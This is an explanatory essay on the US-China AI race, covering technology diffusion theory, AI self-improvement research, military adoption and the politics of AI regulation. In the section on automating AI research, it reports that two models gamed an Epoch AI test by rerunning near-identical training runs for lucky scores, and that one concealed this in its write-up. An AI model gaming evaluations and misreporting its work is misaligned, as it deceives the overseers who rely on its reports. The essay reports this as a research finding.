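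Supporters of China's approach expect the country to gain from AI through manufacturing. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, China could raise productivity substantially by putting AI into its strongest industries, even if its best models and chips lag behind America's. It could then spend the proceeds on better models and more infrastructure. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so if AI made factories 10% more productive in both countries, China's GDP would rise by about 2.5% and America's by 1%.

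The same arithmetic favours the United States if AI mainly improves services, which make up nearly 80% of the American economy and not quite 60% of the Chinese one. A 10% improvement in services would add almost 8% to the American economy and less than 6% to the Chinese one. Today's language models are best at handling text and writing software, which are mostly service work. Japan fell behind in the 1990s when its services made poor use of computers. Chinese factories lead in robots, but Japan's experience suggests that it matters more whether Chinese hospitals, shops and offices are using AI well, and CNNIC's survey of manufacturers does not cover them.

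## Whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies

Ding's account depends on AI spreading roughly as electricity and computers did, with the largest gains arriving decades after invention. If it does, the adoption figures for 2026 are only an early sign of which country will benefit most. If AI spreads much faster, or begins to improve itself, the history of those technologies may be a poor guide. Reviewers of Ding's book have also raised objections that apply to any technology.

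### Objections to Ding's theory

Reviewing Ding's work alongside colleagues, Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, found its history persuasive but doubted that governments could use it. He argued that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy ended up with wider uses than AI, for example, a country that had prepared for AI would probably have built the wrong institutions.

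Ding replied that researchers can estimate how general a technology is before its full effects appear. Sergio Petralia, for instance, finds patents that use vocabulary related to a technology and counts the technical classes they fall into. Patents that mention electric motors might cover pumps, looms and trams, while those that mention a dye would probably cover little beyond chemicals and cloth. Ding offered a simpler test in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. AI is changing electric cars, by predicting when they need maintenance, but not the other way around. He therefore thinks China's strength in electric cars will not transform its economy.

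These tests make it reasonable to treat AI as a general-purpose technology now. They are less useful for predicting which country will rise, because they don't show when a technology will bring economic benefits. A patent count in 1900 might well have ranked electricity above machine tools, yet by Ding's account it was machine tools that had helped the United States overtake Britain.

Drezner also objected that if the gains take decades, the events that decide which country leads happen long before anyone notices, and few politicians will spend money on a result they will not be in office to see. Ding pointed to the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as a long-term investment, provided the government fully carries them out. He added that leaders can at least learn from his research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's supply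 of AI engineers. Beyond that, he thought his job was to explain how technology affects great powers, and that acting on it was up to politicians.

The advice about students is the better reply, because it doesn't require politicians to wait decades for a reward. The CHIPS Act partly supports Drezner, since Congress acted much faster on chip factories, which open within a few years, than on skills.

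Drezner also called the book "devoid of politics", since new technology creates losers as well as winners and the losers may resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, political scientists at the University of California, Irvine, cited the Trump administration and Congress blocking renewable energy as an example. They also asked why some countries build better skill infrastructure than others. Ding accepted that he had not explained this and suggested that decentralised education systems may respond faster when firms need new skills. He also noted that support for a leading sector gives a few firms large benefits, so they have more reason to lobby than the many firms that each gain a little from policies to spread a technology. This may be one reason the 2025 American plan offered loans and insurance to AI exporters but mostly meetings and studies to firms that might adopt AI.

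Ding's suggestion about decentralisation also implies that direction from the top will be a weak way to spread AI in China. He said in the interview that it works for high-speed rail but much less well for general-purpose technologies, because small and medium-sized firms have to decide for themselves that the technology is worth using. AI Plus will test this, though the result will be hard to judge because it depends on whose measure of success is used, a general problem that Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who reviewed the book, has raised.

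#### Skilled workers

Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. This question is a bigger threat to Ding's theory than Drezner's objections, but Ding's published reply does not answer it. Factory owners needed engineers to redesign their plants around electric motors. An AI agent can do part of the equivalent work by writing the software that connects a model to a company's records. If agents could do all of it, China's shortage of people with AI skills would matter much less. Compute would matter more, because the agents run on it, and the United States has far more of it than China.

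In late 2026, AI agents could not do all of a research group's work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When a colleague tried something similar the previous February, AI failed every task. At 65%, a firm still needs someone who can tell which parts are wrong, but with progress this fast, a country planning its training for the 2030s can't assume that need will last.

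Forecasts of how AI will affect workers differ widely. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes three views: AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. It notes that all three could happen at once. Ding's theory fits the last two, in which people still have to learn to use AI in their trades.

### How fast AI is spreading

The table compares generative AI with three earlier technologies. The dates are approximate, since historians disagree about when each one began to matter.

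| Technology | Starting point | Wide use | Clear effect on productivity | Years from start to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's engine, about 1775 | British textile mills, 1840s | After about 1840 | About 65 |
| Electricity | Industrial dynamo, 1871 | Over half of the power in American factories, 1919 | 1920s | About 50 |
| Computers | First commercial machines, early 1950s | Offices, 1980s | After 1995 | About 45 |
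| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | About half of working-age Americans, 2025 | Not yet clear | – |

AI has reached individual users far faster than earlier technologies did, mainly because people already had phones and an internet connection, whereas electricity required power stations and wires. But the slowest step in adopting electricity and computers was reorganising work around them. In late 2026, most American businesses did not yet use AI, and many of those that did had probably changed little else about how they worked.

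Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, a paper on technology and armies, estimated that AI's main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and assumed that AI would take as long as electricity had. Citing work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, they acknowledged that the wait may be getting shorter, which fits the table. If the wait for AI were 25 years from ChatGPT's release, the economic gains would become clear in the late 2040s. The starting date matters almost as much as the speed, since counting the same 25 years from the early 2010s would move the gains to the late 2030s.

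#### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate inventing new methods, such as language models, from developing products that use them and from people deciding to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not automatically speed up the others. This is close to Ding's view, and they cite him for it.

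*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) applies the argument to medicine. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Suppose that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI cut discovery to four months, the whole process would still take more than eight years, only about 30% less than before. Kapoor and colleagues think many people either ignore the trials or treat them as fixed. They would ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

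Hong and colleagues observed a similar gap in late 2026, when AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores. Tests tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for them.

Software is the main exception to the pattern of slow adoption, as the rapid growth of AI agents' work on GitHub shows. Unlike surgeons and bridge engineers, programmers can test their work within minutes, undo mistakes and proceed without a regulator's approval. So AI will probably spread at very different speeds in different industries, and its average speed across the economy will depend on how much of the economy resembles programming.

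### Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI research resembles programming in most of these respects. This is why people such as Aschenbrenner, who expect an intelligence explosion in which AI rapidly improves itself, do not consider the slow spread of electricity a convincing precedent for AI.

The companies report progress in this direction. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a loosely worded instruction. Post-training teaches a model that can already produce text to follow instructions and solve problems. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than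 most institutions are prepared for".

Both companies have commercial reasons to describe their models as capable, though OpenAI's own risk assessment was more restrained. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could make a discovery of their own. The researchers chose a recent human invention, a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide when to stop.

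Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of training time. In Epoch AI's full results, Fable 5 reached 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a good score. Their records show that they knew this was misleading, and Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up. A company using such agents would need people to check everything the agents reported, which would reduce the time saved.

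Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method from their training data, did better but still did not match it. This suggests that AI has difficulty not only coming up with research ideas but also carrying them out. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a research task without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method, though some models did much better than others. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

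The Epoch AI test covers a single invention, and newer models were available when the results came out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models would have scored much worse a year earlier. The test also does not measure how much AI speeds up human researchers. Such a speedup could considerably shorten the time between new models without producing an explosion. The evidence of late 2026 therefore suggests that no intelligence explosion is under way yet, but it gives little reason to rule one out within a few years.

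### How long a lead has to be

The speed of improvement affects Ding's argument. In the earlier example of two countries, B starts five years after A but adopts a technology twice as fast, so by year 30 it is used in 75% of B's economy and 45% of A's. This assumes that both countries have the same version of the technology, which is unlikely if A keeps inventing.

Suppose instead that the technology doubles in value every five years and that B always uses a version five years old. B's version is worth half as much as A's, so B's 75% is worth 37.5 against A's 45, and A is ahead despite its slower adoption. If B is only six months behind, its version is worth about 93% as much as A's, so B's 75% is worth about 70 and B is well ahead.

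The result changes if the technology improves faster. The table shows what B's 75% is worth when B is six months behind, and the lag at which A's 45% would match it.

| Time for the technology to double in value | Worth of B's 75% with a six-month lag | Lag at which A and B are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 70 | 3.7 years |
| 2 years | 63 | 18 months |
| 1 year | 53 | 9 months |
| 8 months | 45 | 6 months |
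| 6 months | 37.5 | 4 months |

In this example, A's lead outweighs B's wider use only if the lead is longer than about three-quarters of the time the technology takes to double in value. A lead of a few months therefore matters little if AI becomes more useful at the pace of most technologies, but a lot if its value doubles in less than eight months.

The lag is close to the six months Kahl estimated for leading Chinese companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

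The doubling time is much harder to know. Test scores and computing efficiency have improved very quickly, but a hospital does not become twice as productive when its model becomes twice as efficient. Hong and colleagues observe that economic impact lags behind test scores, which suggests that AI's value to ordinary firms doubles much more slowly than its abilities do. If so, the country that uses AI more widely would gain more, even with slightly older models.

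An intelligence explosion would reverse this. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, a six-month lead would bring a 300-fold gap in efficiency. If usefulness grew in proportion, B's 75% would be worth about a quarter of a point against A's 45. It almost certainly would not, because firms would still need time to apply the new models, but the calculation explains why people who expect an explosion focus so much on months rather than the decades that concern Ding.

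### Military adoption

Governments have more reason to hurry in military affairs, because an army can lose a war before its slower reforms take effect. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* uses the history of electricity to argue that a general-purpose technology still takes decades to change armed forces. Its effects come from many separate uses, some of them dull, and from the factories behind the army as well as its weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914. By the end of the First World War, its factories, many running on cheap electricity, were making 30,000 a year.

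People at the time expected more dramatic military uses of electricity. Magazines predicted electric rays that would destroy armies, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill an army at the flip of a switch. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and was one of the best-informed people in the field, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But communications became one of electricity's most important military uses, and radar, which helped to decide the Second World War, arrived about 70 years after the first industrial dynamo.

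Adoption was slow even where the benefit was clear. British warships carried radio by 1900, but Britain had only a patchy worldwide network when war broke out in 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers thought orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea.

#### Britain and Russia

Ding and Dafoe argue that armies with strong civilian industries behind them gain most from a general-purpose technology. Russia's army promoted electricity energetically and had excellent electric mines, and in 1904 Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical company and depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. One of its two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders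 from their poorly protected radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, built the best wireless intelligence service of the war.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference even if electricity played no special role. Ding and Dafoe therefore compared the two countries' submarines, which needed a small group of specialists instead of a broad industry. Russia did much better there. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. The comparison helps, but Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines too, and Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case cannot establish a general rule.

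If the rule applies to AI, an army needs many engineers who can adapt ordinary models to particular jobs more than it needs a few star researchers. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI might instead spread quickly to every army and narrow the gaps between them. Open-weight models make this more plausible, since any army can download one. Ding and Dafoe would reply that a model is like a dynamo, and that an army benefits from it only after changing how its units work.

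#### The American order

Hegseth's January 2026 order, with its slogan "speed wins", has a much shorter time horizon. The Department of War expects AI to redefine military affairs within the next decade, and most of the order's demands have deadlines of a few months. But the order has more in common with Ding and Dafoe's argument than the slogan suggests. It calls on officers to redesign their procedures as if AI had existed when they first wrote them, much as factory owners eventually redesigned their factories around electric motors. One of its seven leading projects would give AI models to all three million military and civilian staff, and each command must appoint someone to lead AI integration. The order also directs departments to use special pay rules to hire technical experts.

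The order is less convincing about how to measure success. It bases future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how much it affects their missions. Usage is easy to count, but a unit could raise it by asking a chatbot to draft emails. The effect on a mission is much harder to judge in peacetime. The order also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and it lists testing and certification among the obstacles. Those requirements cause some of the delay Ding and Dafoe describe, but some of them exist to find out whether a system works.

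US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, has since used Claude in combat, through a Palantir system called Maven in Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the operation put AI at the heart of American warfighting. Maven took about eight years to reach this point, since it grew out of the drone-footage project that Google left in 2018. The operation came decades before the 2050s, but Ding and Dafoe's prediction for that decade concerns use across all the armed forces. Russian and Japanese ships used radio in war in 1904, and navies took another ten years to make it routine.

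AI is also spreading to less visible uses. In October the Pentagon began a pilot programme in which AI will help decide how to classify and handle sensitive documents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If Ding and Dafoe are right, many small improvements like this could matter more than a new weapon.

Hegseth has given more attention to weapons. In September he announced a twelfth combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

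The armed forces also depend on civilian companies, as they did with electricity. In June Trump told the FBI and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies that make frontier models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). The same memo bars companies from altering models in military use without prior approval (Chen 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*). That protects soldiers from sudden changes to systems they rely on, but it could slow the rapid updates Hegseth asked for in January.

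The Pentagon's capacity to check these systems has grown more slowly than its plans for them. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to government auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

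## What the race argument has done to American regulation and public debate, 2024–2026

Hegseth's order lists testing among the obstacles to faster military use of AI. Technology companies and their allies have similarly argued that civilian regulation would slow American developers and let China overtake them. Legislators heard this argument in most of the big fights over AI law between 2024 and 2026, and often decided against the people who made it.

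The most detailed study of the industry's use of the argument is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (who also co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric), Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It concludes that the industry has used the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's Transformer article on the findings compares what executives and investors said about China, in advertisements, testimony and submissions to the government, with the policies they were asking for and the money they stood to make.

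Military contracts are the simplest example. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir, whose chief executive has also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Successful lobbying would explain these figures, but so would the Pentagon's own interest in AI, which the war in Ukraine gave it new reasons to pursue.

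The study and the article are not independent, because Liu helped write both and Hashim is Transformer's editor. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. It also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. This funding might lead a reader to expect Transformer to be hard on opponents of safety rules, but Liu's account is more credible because she also names two of the foundation's own grantees, the think tanks RAND and CSET, among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

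Lobbying texts are poor evidence of motive, because an executive who sincerely fears China and one who only wants a contract would write much the same letter. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe the argument. Knowing when someone first made it can sometimes help. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the Senate's attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, did not invent the argument for that fight, since he was already warning in 2016 about ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*.

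The texts are better evidence of what lobbyists think will work. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen has said that when he mentions China to Washington policymakers who favour regulating AI, they start talking about beating the Chinese. Hashim told the same magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works", but he co-wrote the study, so this is not independent evidence.

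### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for safety and adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Congress had passed nothing similar, so the bill would have set a de facto national standard, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024).

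Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, mentioned China only once in a letter (OpenAI, 2024), arguing that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries such as China. He mostly argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024).

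Anthropic's chief executive wanted democracies to stay ahead of China in AI, but the company still told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message does not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that AI should be regulated federally rather than by states, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

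Few people believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill because it was too narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter that Newsom had recently worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry. He suggested three more likely reasons: concern for Californian companies, heavy lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. None of these requires believing that China would benefit. The race argument may have made the lobbying more effective, but the public record does not show that it decided the outcome.

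States continued to regulate frontier models after the veto. Newsom signed a narrower law a year later, and by June 2026 New York and Illinois had frontier safety laws too.

### OpenAI's advice to the White House

In March 2025 OpenAI answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI plan. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times, and in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. It cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, increase the government's own use of AI and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google took a milder tone, writing that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

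OpenAI mentioned China once in its letter to a Democratic state senator and more than 30 times in its letter to the White House seven months later. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, which gave American companies a real reason to worry more. But OpenAI was also writing to a different reader, a White House that had already declared its aim of global dominance in AI.

The administration's plan, published that July, matched OpenAI's proposals on data centres, government use of AI and discouraging state regulation. It is hard to credit OpenAI's submission for this, because Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order on AI and did so on his first day in office. The plan left out copyright in training data, on which the administration had made no such promise. OpenAI's argument about China was therefore most successful where the White House already agreed with the company.

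Personal ties are another explanation. Among Trump's technology advisers, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman personally. People with this much access may not need a persuasive argument to influence policy, but a patriotic one makes it easier for officials to defend their decisions.

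### The ban on state AI laws

The argument's clearest test came in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax bill with a clause stopping states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws was making it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to PBS. Cruz promoted the idea that month at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where Altman told him it was hard to see how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that David Sacks and Kratsios backed the ban and that it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

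Because the Senate was using a procedure reserved for budget matters, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new grants would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. This satisfied the Senate's rules but gave rural states another reason to object.

The opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and stop people from copying musicians' voices and likenesses. She agreed with Cruz on a shorter ban, then abandoned the deal. Early on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

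The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. A senator could believe the US was in a race with China and still think that a Tennessee law about singers' voices had little to do with it.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were still in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending. The libertarian magazine regretted the Senate's decision.

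### Later attempts

Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so supporters of a single national rule still needed legislation.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a much narrower override of state laws than Cruz had wanted. It would last three years and cover only laws on how companies develop models. States could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would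 have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day.

The distinction between developing a model and using it has been important since the first big Senate hearings on AI in 2023. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) recounts how Christina Montgomery of IBM asked senators then for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses and none for the technology itself. Newsom took a similar view in his veto. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer this approach, because it moves responsibility to the hospitals, banks and employers that buy their models. Obernolte and Trahan instead proposed federal rules on development itself, though most of them require disclosure.

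Neither sponsor named China in announcing the draft. Obernolte said it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said it would not smother American innovation. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it.

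The states kept their AI laws. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. By December Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in November's elections, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard.

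### Advertising and campaign money

Companies also made the argument to the public in advertisements. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. Later in 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that uncoordinated state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

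That August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz started Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs for state politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Mark Zuckerberg was still making his 2018 argument in August 2026, when he called for actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

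According to the AI Now Institute, companies once used the race argument mainly to keep the government away, and now also use it to ask for help with power, land and contracts. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the argument hides the competition that most concerns the companies. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that American companies are running the real race to AGI mainly "against each other". A rule that applied equally to all of them would not change which of them was ahead.

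### Whether rules would cost America its lead

The argument has serious defenders who do not lobby for the industry. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official now at CSIS, told Roll Call that the stakes are very high because China uses data to monitor its citizens and suppress dissent, and countries that buy its technology may adopt its approach. Joe Khawam, another former State Department official, said the competition "is real" but called the race framing incomplete. He thinks politicians use the framing to "unlock" policies they should defend on their merits, such as overriding state laws.

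Complying with different state laws does cost companies money. Suppose that each state's AI law costs a company $100,000 a year and that 20 states have different laws. The total of $2 million would hardly matter to OpenAI but could ruin a firm with ten employees. This is a good reason to have one set of rules, or to exempt small firms, as SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have done. But it is a weak justification for the ban on state laws proposed in 2025, which contained no federal standard to replace them and would have left many areas without rules.

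If a safety rule delayed every American release by a month and no Chinese company faced a similar delay, a six-month American lead in the products people can buy would shrink to five months. The lead in the laboratory would shrink by less, because a company can train its next model while it tests the last one. People who want to reach AGI first care mostly about the laboratory lead, so on their own view testing before release should set them back only a little. Rules that limited training itself would set them back much more.

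Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that giving up safety rules would be a bad bargain even for someone who cares only about national security. He calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the three assumptions behind it.

Like Arbel and Tokson, he doubts that a lead will last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for a temporary advantage. A defender of the race argument could conclude the opposite, that delay is most dangerous for a country with a small lead. A small gap in scores can also still mean a lead of several months.

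Abiri also denies that rules slow innovation much. He writes that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry but "created Tesla and BYD". That is too strong, since both carmakers also received large subsidies. One of the reviews he cites gives better support, finding that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology. But a rule on exhaust fumes gives engineers something specific to improve, which a requirement to publish safety plans may not do.

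Abiri's strongest argument concerns security. A country that abandons its safeguards exposes its own people to whatever its companies release. He expects harm first from cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, then from biological weapons, and eventually from AGI that nobody controls. A lead over China would not protect Americans from a terrorist who used an American model to make a pathogen. This argument applies mainly to rules against catastrophic harm, and has little to do with state laws on hiring or musicians' likenesses. And if Chinese companies released equally capable models without safeguards, American rules would protect Americans only in part. Abiri answers that both countries must stop deregulating, since each uses the other as its reason to do so.

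### Both parties

Republicans mostly cite the race when they want less regulation or more construction. Members of the House have used it to support coal power, faster permits and a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Democrats cite it to attack Trump's chip sales. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race". Because the race argument is used to support so many policies, it does little to help anyone choose between them. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained in January 2026 that his colleagues kept saying America must win but didn't say how.

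The race does not drive everything Washington does about AI. A speaker in a Brookings discussion said that it was not the main motive behind most American policy, though some people on both sides treat it as the purpose of whatever they are working on. The fights over state law support this, since China came up in all of them but senators decided mainly on child safety, broadband and states' rights.

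### Voters and data centres

The public seems to want American leadership in AI but to have little enthusiasm for the technology. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI "critical". In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80% said they were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. An AP-NORC poll that October found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. When NBC News asked voters in early 2026 which party would handle AI well, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither.

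Someone can want America to stay ahead of China and still want both countries to slow down. The polls do not show whether talk of a race changes anyone's mind. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask two similar groups the same question about regulation and mention China to only one of them.

Data centres have made this unease a voting issue. Residents who oppose them cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In spring 2026 some supporters of the industry attributed the opposition partly to Chinese propaganda. Kelly of the American Edge Project wrote that Beijing could not build as much as America and was trying to persuade Americans to restrain themselves. He cited an article about Chinese state media reports that data centres were raising American energy costs.

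*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that experts thought it far-fetched that China was driving opposition to data centers. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, said that Chinese state media tend to take advantage of arguments Americans are already having. Reports in Chinese media are evidence that the Chinese government likes the dispute, but they do not show that the coverage persuaded anyone in Ohio or Virginia, where people could already see their own electricity bills.

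On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results don't represent national opinion. Voters may also want more data centres elsewhere in America. But the votes are good evidence that appeals to national competition do not outweigh local drawbacks.

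Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, had expected this. He told Roll Call that talk of a race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans, but that politicians had already asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, and most were unwilling. If enough towns refuse data centres, people who worry about the race will have a real problem, because China builds power stations much faster than the United States. Companies could respond by paying more of the local costs, which would probably persuade more voters than warnings about China.

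### Suspicion of Chinese people

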